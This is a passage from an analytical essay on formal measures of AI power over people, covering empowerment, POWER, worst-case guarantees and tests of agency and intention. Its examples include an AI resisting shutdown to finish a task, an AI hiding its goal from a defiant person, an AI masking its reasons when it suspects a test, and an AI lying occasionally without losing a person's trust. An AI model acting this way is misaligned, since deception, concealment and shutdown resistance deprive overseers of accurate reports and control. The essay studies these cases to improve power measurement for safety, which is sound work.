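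Following is not always a disadvantage. Zrnic and colleagues point out that in a game of pure conflict it is never worse than leading, and in two standard prediction problems they find that both sides do at least as well when the people lead. But in Chicken the follower swerves, and in the used-car sale the follower accepts the other side's price. An AI that always adapts immediately to what people do could lose to a slow opponent who is known not to change.

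Recalculating faster also does not restore the 0.9 in the meeting example. Suppose the AI recalculates every evening and always goes to the room where the person has lately been more likely to be. If she knows this and wants to avoid the AI, she can choose her room by coin toss, and the AI again meets her only half the time. To do better, it would have to see which room she entered before choosing its own, and then the two would no longer be choosing at the same moment.

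## How does resistance appear in the measure?

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. A folded measure also starts from probabilities, but these assume that the person keeps to a fixed policy, so they already include any resistance she offers. If she refuses one request in ten, the transition function gives her compliance a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. If she never refuses, the score does not show what would happen if she did.

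### Noise and defiance

In the lamp model, the person goes to the room the AI asks for with probability q. Suppose she dislikes taking orders from the AI and tosses a coin each time to decide whether to comply. Then q is 0.5, and the AI's empowerment is only the 1 bit it gets from the lamp. The score would be the same if she had never heard the requests and wandered at random, or if a faulty intercom named the wrong room half the time.

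If she is so hostile that she always does the opposite of what the AI asks, q is 0, but the AI's empowerment is still 2 bits and its POWER is still 0.80, exactly as with an obedient person. This is because swapping the labels on the two requests turns the defiant person into the obedient one, and neither formula depends on labels. Empowerment falls by 0.47 bits if she refuses one request in ten and by a whole bit if she refuses half of them, but by only 0.47 bits if she refuses nine in ten.

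Political scientists came across the same case, Dahl's negative power, in studies of voting. *Various Concepts of Power Equivalence Among Ostensibly Unrelated Approaches* (1976) remarks that a legislator whose support made bills less likely to pass would pretend to oppose those she favoured.

The AI has to know that the person is defiant. If she is equally likely to be someone who always obeys or someone who always does the opposite, the AI cannot predict where she will go after its first request. Her response shows which kind of person she is, and from then on her room adds a full bit to the AI's measured power either way.

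Defiance is as useful to the AI as obedience only because there are two rooms. With more rooms, someone who avoids the room the AI names can still choose among the others. If she chooses at random, the AI can keep her out of a particular room but cannot determine which room she enters.

| Number of rooms | Bits from her room if she obeys | Bits from her room if she goes anywhere else |
|---|---|---|
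| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.15 |

With k rooms, the defiant person contributes log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

The score at q = 0 is right as a measure of control over outcomes. If room A is on fire, her safety depends on whether the AI gets her into the room or keeps her out, and it can do either. A safety assessor who ignored the AI's ability to move a defiant person would underestimate the danger to her.

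The score is wrong as a measure of authority. Weber uses a separate term, *Herrschaft*, for the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a specific content. At q = 0 that probability is zero. For Weber, people obey only if the content of the command becomes the basis of what they do, so a coin-tosser who happens to end up in the right room has not obeyed. He also excludes influence that comes merely from a strong position. A bank that can dictate terms to other banks because it dominates the market has power over them, but it has authority only if it can give them orders and expect them to comply because they are orders.

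An AI with authority can tell people what it is trying to achieve, but an AI that relies on defiance has to hide it. Once the person learns that the AI wants her in room A, she can avoid that room whatever the AI tells her, and it loses its control over her. An AI that maximised its empowerment would gain equally from an obedient person and a defiant one, so it would have no reason to prefer either, but it would have a reason to make an unpredictable person predictable.

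### Power that lasts while nobody objects

Obedience raises a different problem, as in Tarsney's example of friends who defer to each other when ordering a pizza. Suppose there are three friends and three toppings, each of which they can include or leave off, so there are eight possible pizzas. Treating the other two friends as part of the environment gives each friend 3 bits of empowerment, because the others would go along with any of the eight. This matches Tarsney's verdict that each friend has absolute power. But if two of the friends began to insist on different pizzas, these scores would not show which of them, if either, would get their way.

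One can doubt that this is power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses at length the political theorist Brian Barry, who treats power as the ability to overcome resistance, whether or not any occurs. He distinguishes it from luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and from decisiveness, the increase in that probability if you do try. The friends are lucky when they get the mushrooms they all wanted. Each is also decisive, because any of them could get anchovies by asking. But Barry measures power by the range of unfavourable preferences among other people under which someone would still be decisive, and for the friends that range could be very small. By the same reasoning, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but not more powerful.

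Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's approach, defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, taken over all the preferences that other people might have. Suppose the AI can only make requests over the intercom, and wants the person to be in room A. She is equally likely to want to be in room A, to want to be in room B or not to mind, and she does as the AI asks only if she doesn't mind. The AI then succeeds with probability 2/3, and half of that is luck, because it comes from the case in which she would have gone to room A anyway. If she happens not to mind, treating her as part of the environment would give a probability of 1. A modeller who uses Dowding's definition has to choose a probability distribution over other people's preferences, much as POWER needs one over the AI's goals.

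Lukes and Haglund object that this approach too readily attributes the absence of opposition to luck. Powerful people influence what others believe their interests to be, and they can make it harder to organise opposition. In the United States, for example, companies have wide leeway to penalise workers who try to form a union, and face only mild penalties when they break the law. The absence of open opposition may therefore be an effect of power. Similarly, an AI's users might never challenge it because they rely on the AI's own reports to learn whether there is anything to challenge.

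This objection supports folding people into the environment, which counts their deference towards the AI's power whatever its source. But the resulting score doesn't distinguish deference that would end at the first disagreement from deference that would be too damaging for anyone to withdraw. To tell them apart, a modeller has to calculate what the AI could do if people stopped deferring.

### What the AI can guarantee

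Guaranteed power is what an agent can secure whatever the others do. For an outcome X, such as the person being in room A, the AI's guarantee is

G_AI(X | s) = max over π_AI of min over π_H of P(X | s, π_AI, π_H)

For each policy the AI could follow, the modeller finds the human policy that makes X least likely and then picks the AI policy for which this minimum is highest. The same procedure works for rewards, with the value of a policy replacing the probability of X. The psychologist John French, cited by Dahl, gave an older definition with a similar form, in which A's power over B's opinion is the greatest force A can exert on B minus the greatest resisting force B can mobilise.

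This distinguishes the person who walks where the AI asks from the person on the conveyor. The AI's guarantee that she will be in room A is 0 in the walking world, because she could go to room B, and 1 in the conveyor world, because no policy of hers changes where she ends up. The AI can guarantee either lamp setting in both worlds.

| | Walking | Conveyor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the AI gets her to room A, folded | 1 | 1 |
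| Probability that the AI gets her to room A, guaranteed | 0 | 1 |
| Empowerment, folded | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Empowerment, worst case over her policies | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| POWER, folded | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| POWER, worst case over her policies | 0.47 | 0.80 |

Empowerment is lowest when the person ignores the AI's requests, since doing the opposite of each request would restore the AI's one bit. The worst case for POWER is a person who knows the AI's goal and works against it. She sees the lamp setting and goes to the room with the lower reward, so the AI's best choice is the setting whose lower reward is higher. Averaged over goals, this gives 7/15, or about 0.47. That is less than the 1/2 an AI would score if someone shut it down, because nobody opposes an AI that is switched off. No ordinary person would produce this figure, since she would have to oppose every goal the AI might have, including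 the ones she shares.

Guarantees compete with one another in a way that folded scores do not. In the walking world, the AI and the person each had 1 bit of control over her room. But if the AI can guarantee X with some probability and she can guarantee that X does not happen with another, the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1:

G_AI(X) + G_H(not X) ≤ 1

The two guarantees can't add up to more than 1. If both sides follow the policies that give them their guarantees, the probabilities that X happens and that it doesn't add up to 1, and neither can be lower than its guarantee. This makes precise Tarsney's remark that one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others lack the power to prevent it. In the example of the robot that wants to meet someone, the AI's figure is 0.9 when the person is treated as part of the environment, but its guarantee is the 0.5 it gets against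 someone who avoids it.

Like folding, a guarantee avoids the problem of multiple equilibria, because assuming the worst case turns the interaction into a two-player zero-sum game, which has a single value. According to *Various Concepts of Power Equivalence Among Ostensibly Unrelated Approaches*, a player's power in such games equals this value under all the main game-theoretic solution concepts.

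However, taking the minimum over the person's policies can credit her with knowledge she lacks. Suppose the AI locks her in a room with a six-digit keypad by the door. One of her possible policies is to type the correct code at once, so the AI's guarantee of keeping her in is 0, even if she has no idea what the code is. The winning lottery ticket raises the same problem. The remedy is to model her ignorance by treating the code as a random draw that her policy cannot depend on. If she has one attempt, the guarantee is then 0.999999.

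Guarantees also leave out what an agent can allow others to do. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers*, give an example with two robots that control a warehouse gate. The senior robot can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to the junior one. In one version delegation works, and in the other the gate closes whenever the senior robot delegates. In both versions the senior robot can guarantee an open gate or a closed one, and the junior robot can guarantee neither. Treating the junior robot as part of the environment doesn't distinguish the versions either, because the senior robot has 1 bit of empowerment in both.

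Chen and colleagues use the term "alpha powers" for the sets of outcomes an agent can enforce. To distinguish the two versions, they use "actual powers", which record exactly which outcomes remain possible after each action. The senior robot has an action that leaves both outcomes open only in the version where delegation works. If the junior robot were a person, this would be the difference between an AI that can hand over a decision and one that can only appear to. The person's folded score would differ between the versions if the AI's policy was to delegate, because she would then control the gate only in the version where delegation works. Her guarantee would be zero in both versions, because the AI might stop delegating.

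### Different measures for the person and the AI

Adam Oberman uses a guarantee for the person but not for the AI in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, the model of an adviser whose messages the person follows with probability ε. The rest of the time she acts on a policy of her own that doesn't depend on what the messages say. For a utility function u, her guaranteed value in state x is

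W_u(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V_u(x, ε; π, σ)

where π is her own policy and σ is the adviser's policy for sending messages. Her power is the whole collection of these values, one for every possible u. She has at least as much power in one situation as in another only if her guaranteed value is at least as high under every u, so many situations have no ranking. Oberman's example is a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere.

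Suppose she chooses in each round between a hard task, worth 1 to her, and an easy one, worth 0. Without advice, she always does the hard one. If she follows advice 30 per cent of the time, her guaranteed value is 0.7 per round, because the adviser might recommend the easy task every round. If the adviser always recommended the hard task, she would get 1 per round, but her guaranteed value would still be 0.7.

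Oberman calls the minimum "a normative commitment" and links it to the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. In that account, people are unfree if they are at the mercy of someone else, even if that person never interferes. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the account to AI, quotes Pettit's definition that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make.

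The minimum measures the adviser's capacity to interfere at will, but not whether it can do so with impunity. It includes messages that would get the adviser shut down afterwards, because the calculation assumes an adviser that aims only to lower the person's value and cannot be deterred. An off switch raises her guarantee if using it stops further losses, but not by deterring the adviser.

Heitzig and Potham use the worst case only to model how the human plans. Their final score uses the policy the robot actually follows, so a reliably helpful robot's help counts toward the human's score even though she could not guarantee it.

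Oberman measures the adviser's power by how far its messages could shift the person's actions and states away from her default course. Over many steps, this is the largest time-discounted shift that any messaging policy could produce. The person keeps to her default policy except when she follows the advice, so the measure folds her into the environment and makes no allowance for her fighting back.

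If the aim is caution, it makes sense to measure the person's power and the AI's power differently. A worst-case measure of the person's power is cautious because it assumes that the AI will do its worst, but a worst-case measure of the AI's power is optimistic because it assumes that people will resist as effectively as they can. By that measure, an AI would have no power over what people do, even if they followed its every request, as long as they could refuse. Oberman gives the related reason that we want to know what the person can still secure and how far the adviser could push events off course, including by destroying things.

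### What it costs to refuse

Real people usually stop resisting when the consequences are bad enough. In Dahl's example, the threat to fail Jones made him almost certain to read the book. Yet the teacher's guarantee that he will read it is 0, since Jones could leave the book shut and fail. Similarly, an armed robber cannot guarantee that the victim will hand over a wallet, only that the victim will either hand it over or get shot. A definition based on guarantees therefore misses the power that robbers have over what their victims do.

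John Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that measures based only on changes in B's behaviour, such as Dahl's, need two further quantities. The costs of A's power are what A gives up to acquire or use it. The strength of A's power is what B would lose by not complying. Harsanyi developed a separate game-theoretic measure for cases where each side can pressure the other.

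Suppose that in the walking world the AI can threaten to turn off the heating in room B if the person stays there. A night in the cold is as bad for the person as losing $30, and warming the room again costs the AI $8. The strength of the AI's power is then $30 and the cost is $8, which it pays only if it carries out the threat. Someone who would pay up to $20 to avoid room A goes there, while someone who would pay $50 stays in room B and puts up with the cold.

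One way to combine this with a guarantee is to take the minimum only over policies that cost the person no more than a given amount. The AI's guarantee that she will be in room A is then 1 for any amount below $30 and 0 from $30 upwards. If the AI doesn't control the heating, the guarantee is 0 at every amount, because refusing costs her nothing. On the conveyor, it is 1 at every amount. A robber's guarantee would stay at 1 until the amount reached the value the victim puts on staying alive. This measure seems closer to what people mean by overcoming resistance than either the folded score or the unlimited worst case.

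The resources an AI needs to apply pressure also matter, since an AI that needs few can pressure many people at once. Empowerment ignores the resources the AI's actions use. POWER accounts for them only if they are part of the state, and even then, with independent random rewards, a state reached by using more resources is as likely as not to have the higher reward.

Harsanyi's strength measures what a person would lose by refusing, so it does not cover the conveyor case, where there is no act of refusal. *Various Concepts of Power Equivalence Among Ostensibly Unrelated Approaches* makes the related criticism that his approach can miss the power of a player who changes the outcome without changing anyone else's behaviour. A modeller would need to report the AI's direct control over what happens to the person separately from the pressure it can put on the person's decisions.

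That pressure also depends on what she wants. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* describes the bases of A's power over B as resources A has that are useful for B's goals. Controlling the heating gives the AI no power over someone who doesn't mind the cold. To calculate how strong the AI's power is, a modeller needs to know what would happen to her if she refused, which the game's original transition function specifies, and how much she would mind, which no transition function contains.

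## Where do intentions go, the person's and the AI's?

A person chooses a room partly because of how much she minds the cold. Folding her into the environment removes such reasons along with her policy. The calculation also leaves out the AI's reasons for moving her.

### Four ways into room A

Suppose a person stands in a corridor between rooms A and B and cannot see into either. An AI has one way of getting her into room A, and it is different in each of four buildings. In the first building, the AI controls a robot that pushes her through the door. In the second, room B is filling with smoke and the AI tells her so. In the third, the AI tells her the same thing, but there is no smoke. In the fourth, it threatens to turn off the heating in room B if she goes there. Each method works nine times in ten, and if the AI does nothing, she tosses a coin to choose a room.

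If the state records only her location, the folded transition function is the same in all four buildings. She ends up in room A with probability 0.9 when the AI uses its method and 0.5 when it doesn't. Looking one step ahead, the AI has 0.15 bits of empowerment and POWER of 0.57 in every building, and Dahl's M is 0.4.

| | Push | True warning | Lie | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that she ends up in room A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
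| Does she choose to go there? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her reason | None | Smoke in room B | Smoke in room B | Room B will be cold |
| Is the reason true? | – | Yes | No | Yes, if the AI would carry out the threat |
| Would she have the reason without the AI? | – | Yes, if she knew about the smoke | No | No |

*Power: A Radical View* (Lukes, 2005) describes a typology of these methods by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. The push is force, which takes away a person's choice between complying and refusing. The threat is coercion, which works by threatening a loss. The true warning is influence, which changes what a person does without a threat. The lie is probably manipulation, because the person mistakes a demand for news. In manipulation, a person complies without recognising the source or the exact nature of the demand. The typology also includes authority, under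 which a person complies because the command seems reasonable by their own values.

Foucault (1982), in *The Subject and Power*, draws a simpler contrast between violence, which acts on bodies or things, and a relation of power, which acts on other people's actions. For Foucault, a relation of power exists only if the person could respond in more than one way, so a slave in chains is under physical constraint and not in a relation of power. The push acts on the person's body, and the other three methods act on what she does.

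The two schemes classify the lie differently. Bachrach and Baratz treat manipulation as an aspect of force, presumably because nobody can refuse a demand they do not recognise. Foucault's contrast groups the lie with the warning, because the person walks into room A herself. Both seem partly right, since she does choose, but she wrongly believes she is choosing between smoke and clean air.

Foucault's contrast marks a real difference, although everyday speech is broader, since we would normally say that someone who can shove people around has power over them. The channel to her action, which distinguished walking from riding the conveyor, also captures this difference. Its capacity is zero for the push if she sets off by coin toss and the robot then pushes her. The capacity is 0.15 bits for the warning, the lie and the threat, so it does not distinguish the warning from the other two.

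A modeller could add the smoke, and the person's belief about it, to the state. The folded transition function would then show that the lie leaves her with a false belief and, if she forms the belief one step before she moves, how much it changes where she ends up. But the same numbers would describe a trolley with a memory cell marked "smoke" that steers it away from room B, so they don't show that the belief gave her a reason.

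Another method is to shape what people want, which Lukes considers the supreme exercise of power. Suppose the AI spends a month making room A attractive to the person, until she goes there nine times in ten whatever the AI does. A modeller who estimates her policy at the end of the month will find that the AI has no influence over which room she chooses, because her new taste is now a fixed part of the modelled environment, like the building. To count the AI's influence, the modeller would have to start at the beginning of the month and include the person's tastes in the state.

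### Telling an agent from a mechanism

According to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the person differs from the trolley because she acts for reasons. The paper's test for whether a system is an agent is whether it would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock may happen to block a pipe perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

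The formal test uses causal models with two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables describe what happens on one occasion, and each has a mechanism variable that specifies how it depends on its causes. In the main example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses to go left or right, and ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3.

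The mouse's decision rule is the mechanism variable for its choice. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, the mouse starts going left once it has had time to learn this. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips to the opposite side, the mouse also changes direction. The experimenter then checks whether these responses stop when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. If they do, the mouse was responding because of the consequences of its choice.

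A further check separates what the mouse wants from what is useful to it. The mouse stops caring about the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, but it still cares about the cheese when the cheese has no further effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the cheese as the goal and the mouse's position as a means.

The same test applies to the person and the trolley. Suppose the left corridor leads to room A and the right to room B. When the AI asks for room A, each takes the left corridor with probability 0.9. The person does so because she wants to go where the AI asks, and the trolley because its program links the request to the left corridor. Builders then swap the corridors' destinations and put up a sign, which the person reads.

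| When the AI asks for room A | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes the left corridor | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Person reaches room A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trolley takes the left corridor | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trolley reaches room A | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The person passes the test because her policy changed when the consequences of her actions changed, while the trolley's policy stayed the same. Before the swap, their folded transition functions were identical.

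In the original game, the person's policy π_H is the mechanism variable for her action, and the transition function P is the mechanism variable for the next state. The test changes P and checks whether π_H responds. Folding her into the environment leaves no separate π_H to check, and a modeller who holds π_H fixed makes her fail the test anyway, because her policy can't respond. If the modeller recalculated P′ for the new corridors with her old policy, she would have a probability of 0.1 of reaching room A, the same as the trolley.

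Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about frozen policies. In their view, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Likewise, they count a reinforcement-learning training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, since a frozen policy no longer adapts. A person modelled as part of the environment does not adapt either, so by the same reasoning they would generally not count as an agent.

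The result of the test depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the test identifies it as the decision. If not, the test identifies the finished thermometer instead, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Similarly, if engineers reprogram the trolley after the swap and the model omits them, the trolley will seem to adapt.

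An experimenter could also detect the person's agency without observing her action. If the experimenter moved the coffee machine from room A to room B and the person started ending up in room B, her location would look like a decision. But the experimenter would have to measure P′ again after moving the machine. An MDP's single transition function stays the same when the modeller changes what the states are worth, so the MDP cannot represent a person who would respond to that change.

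### Moving people as a means, as an end or by accident

The AI's intentions are missing for a simpler reason, since the transition function never contained them. Suppose an AI turns off the heating on the third floor at eight o'clock, and the person working there goes home. One AI might do this to empty the floor, another to send the trolley down a corridor she is blocking, and a third only to save fuel. If all three control the same building, they have the same empowerment. They also have the same POWER, which ignores an AI's actual reward function.

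*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates these cases. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Someone who waters her plants intends them to grow, because she would not bother watering them if they were certain to grow anyway.

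In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative and U the agent's utility. The agent intends the outcomes Y if, for some alternative,

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. Suppose each of the three AIs gets 1 for achieving what it wants and loses 0.1 if it lets the pipes get cold.

| What the AI wants | Heating off | Heating on | Heating on, but she leaves anyway | Does the AI intend her to leave? |
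|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty floor | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | Yes, as an end |
| A clear corridor for the trolley | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | Yes, as a means |
| To save fuel | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | No |

Under this definition, an agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to fetch coffee. It intends to get the beans, operate the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were certain. An experimenter could distinguish the first AI in the table from the second with the same check that separated the cheese from the mouse's position. If boxes block the corridor whether or not the person is there, the second AI no longer has a reason to get rid of her.

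The condition about smaller sets covers actions done for several reasons. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and none of these alone would persuade her. She intends all three together. She does not intend to end up on the charity's mailing list, though she does, because the other three outcomes are enough to persuade her without it. The full definition also takes account of circumstances, so on an evening when the person would have gone home at eight anyway, none of the three AIs intentionally causes her to leave.

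An effect can be certain and still be unintended. In Ward and colleagues' example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because even if its destruction were guaranteed anyway, he would have no reason to spare the garage. Lawyers call knowingly causing an almost certain side effect indirect intent, and Ward and colleagues' definition of intention deliberately excludes it. The fuel-saving AI may therefore know that it is driving someone out into the snow without intending to.

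Accidents are different because the agent does not foresee them. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead but did not intend this death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, an AI that turns off the heating without knowing that anyone is on the third floor moves the person there by accident. A modeller who calculates the AI's score from the building's actual transition function would give it the same score as an AI that knew someone was there.

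Applying the definition directly requires knowing the AI's utility function and beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which we fix the outcome by other means and see whether the agent changes what it does. In the office, someone could send the person home at seven. The AIs that want her gone would then leave the heating on, while the one that wants to save fuel would still turn it off. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally to such interventions and changes its policy only when it gains from the change.

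Earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, illustrate the test. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it kept heading for the far right, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the far right once it had the coin, so it did intend to get the coin.

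Language models are harder to test, because telling a model that an outcome is already settled can also have other effects. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it. But GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. An AI that suspects it is being tested could also keep turning the heating off to hide its original reason for doing so.

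Another kind of evidence comes from how the designers trained the system. Kenton and colleagues discuss recommender systems, which may learn to change people's opinions because some opinions make clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing anyone's mind. Kenton and colleagues show that whether this works depends on how the designers build the user model. If they fit it to records of past users, the predicted clicks depend on how people react to recommendations, and so does the policy the system learns. The system then influences people in a goal-directed way, even though its reward doesn't include their opinions.

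### Does a measure of power need intentions?

A defender of folded measures can say that the measures were never meant to cover intentions. Lukes admits that he was wrong to define power by its exercise in the first edition of his book, because power is a capacity that someone may never use. He draws on the philosopher Peter Morriss, who points out that when we praise or blame people, we look at what they did or failed to do, not at their powers. On this view, a power measure should cover what an AI could do, and we can investigate its reasons separately.

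Not everyone accepts this. One definition, adapted from Bertrand Russell's, limits power to the capacity to produce intended and foreseen effects on others, so unintended side effects do not count. Under that definition, an AI that doesn't know the person is there would have less power over her than its folded score suggests. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* requires only that an agent can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2012), a dialogue about power and social structure, Lukes argues that agents can have power whose effects they do not intend, because we often hold them responsible for such effects, including those of doing nothing.

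The appeal to capacity mostly succeeds for the AI's intentions. According to Lukes, Morriss says we need a concept of power for practical, moral and evaluative purposes. The practical purpose is to find out what others could do for us or to us. Someone deciding whether to connect an AI to a building's door locks needs to know what it could do with them, and the answer should not depend on its present intentions, which retraining or a new user might change. The moral purpose is to decide whom to hold responsible, which requires an account of intention like that of Ward and colleagues as well as a score.

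The capacity must still belong to something that can have intentions. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* covers only the power of intentional agents, not the causal powers that metaphysicians attribute to things in general. A folded measure has no such limit, so a thermostat that can make a room too cold to work in gets a positive score as soon as a modeller lists its settings as actions.

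When applied to the person's intentions, the appeal to capacity is an argument against the folded measure. Lukes describes power as a set of conditional statements about what would happen under a range of circumstances. The folded transition function covers what would happen if the AI acted differently and the person's reasons stayed the same. But the four ways of getting her into room A differ in what would happen if her reasons changed. In the table below, she goes back to tossing a coin whenever the AI's method stops working.

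| Probability that she ends up in room A | Push | True warning | Lie | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| She can see into room B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| She does not mind the cold | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| She stops believing what the AI says | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She braces herself against the robot | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

These are differences in what the AI can do, so a complete description of its capacity would include them. They also matter for Morriss's evaluative purpose, which is to judge how far a society gives people the power to meet their own needs and protects them from the power of others. A window into room B would protect her from the lie but not from the push. The true warning helps her avoid the smoke, as she wants to.

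The warning and the lie are a special case, because an AI that can send one can also send the other. Even an honest AI therefore has the capacity to deceive, and a capacity measure should count it. How much the AI can do with that capacity depends on the person's reasons for believing it. Suppose there is smoke in room B on one evening in a hundred, the AI always warns her when there is, and she learns how often its warnings are false. If she acts on a warning only when it is at least as likely to be true as false, the AI can lie on about one evening in a hundred before she stops listening. Including the true warnings, it can then use the message on about two evenings in a hundred. A transition function that fixes her trust at its present level would let it use the message every evening.

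## What have experiments with fixed human behaviour found?

Fixing a person's trust, habits or route makes experiments much easier to run. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) used this approach in the forum series *Instrumental convergence* to test whether an AI and a human with unrelated goals compete for power. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used it in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, later revised as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, to study how an assistant that empowers one person affects someone else nearby. Some of their findings would hold if the people could adapt, but others probably would not.

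### A human trained before the AI arrives

Harris and simonsdsuo avoided the problem of multiple equilibria by training the agents in turn, reasoning that a powerful AI would learn much faster than a human.

The human learns first. For each of many reward functions, she finds her best policy while the AI moves at random, which represents a person alone in nature before anyone has built the AI. The researchers then freeze her policies. For each pair of reward functions, one for her and one for the AI, the AI finds its best policy against the frozen human. Two averages follow:

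POWER_H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_A(s | π_A, π_H) − R_A(s)]

The AI's score is a folded measure that averages over the human's goals as well as the AI's. The human's score measures how well her old policy works for her once the AI has optimised its own policy around it, and excludes what she could gain by changing hers. This is not POWER in the original sense, because her policy was optimal only while the AI moved at random.

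The smallest experiment used a three-by-three grid with two agents, a human and an AI. They moved at the same time and could share a cell, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Each agent had a reward between 0 and 1 for every joint state, so the human's reward for standing in the centre changed when the AI moved, even though the AI could not touch her.

When the two agents had identical rewards, their POWER scores were necessarily identical too, because they always received the same reward at the same time. The human's POWER was slightly higher with her in a corner and the AI in the centre (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), a difference that depends on her policy being fixed. The researchers interpret this difference as the human trusting the AI to look after her interests. A more mechanical explanation is that the AI chose its policy knowing hers, while she chose hers expecting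 the AI to move at random, so the AI made better use of the same options.

When the rewards were independent, the scores had a correlation of about −0.5 across the 81 joint states. The human's POWER was highest when she was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The researchers call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default" and conclude that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete.

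### Why the scores move in opposite directions

A one-step version of the experiment, with γ close to 0, shows how the negative correlation can arise. The AI knows the human's policy and therefore her next cell, so it has the same POWER as a single agent on this grid. The human doesn't know where the AI will go. The value of each cell she could move to is the average of three, four or five rewards, one for each cell the AI can reach, and she picks the cell with the highest average.

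| | AI in a corner | AI at a side | AI in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's POWER, human in a corner | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Human's POWER, human at a side | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Human's POWER, human in the centre | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| AI's POWER, wherever the human is | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

These scores have a correlation of −0.61 across the 81 joint states, close to the experimental figure. An AI with more options is harder for the human to predict, which lowers her POWER even though the AI is neither blocking her nor working against her. The randomly moving person lowered the AI's POWER in the lamp model in the same way.

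The experiments also found that the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood, which corresponds to the bottom row. Harris and simonsdsuo attribute this to the AI's ability to exploit a fixed, deterministic policy. If the AI knows which cell the human's policy will pick, a human with five cells to choose from is no harder to predict than one with three. The result depends on her policy being fixed and known to the AI. If the AI did not know her goal, it would have to average over her possible moves, and its one-step POWER would range from 0.61 to 0.69, with lower values when she had more options.

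The negative correlation is more robust, at least over one step. It is −0.96 if neither agent knows the other's goal, and −0.61 again if the human can predict the AI but the AI can't predict her.

The result depends on giving each agent a separate reward for every joint state. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, neither would affect the other on this grid, and the correlation would be zero. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that agents tend to compete if they have unrelated goals and each cares where the other is. Agents that share a building will often care where the others are, but this doesn't follow from their goals being unrelated.

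The researchers also measured how similar the goals had to be before the negative correlation between the agents' POWER scores disappeared. They gave the agents identical rewards with probability β and independent rewards otherwise, which makes β the correlation between the rewards. The POWER correlation reached zero at a β of about 0.2. At that point, the AI has exactly the human's goal in about one draw out of five and an unrelated goal in the others, which is different from always having a slightly similar goal. The researchers warn that the relationship between β and the POWER correlation depends strongly on how they mixed the rewards. They also reject reward correlation as a measure of alignment for real applications, because two sets of rewards can be highly correlated overall even when the outcome the AI likes best is one of the worst for the human.

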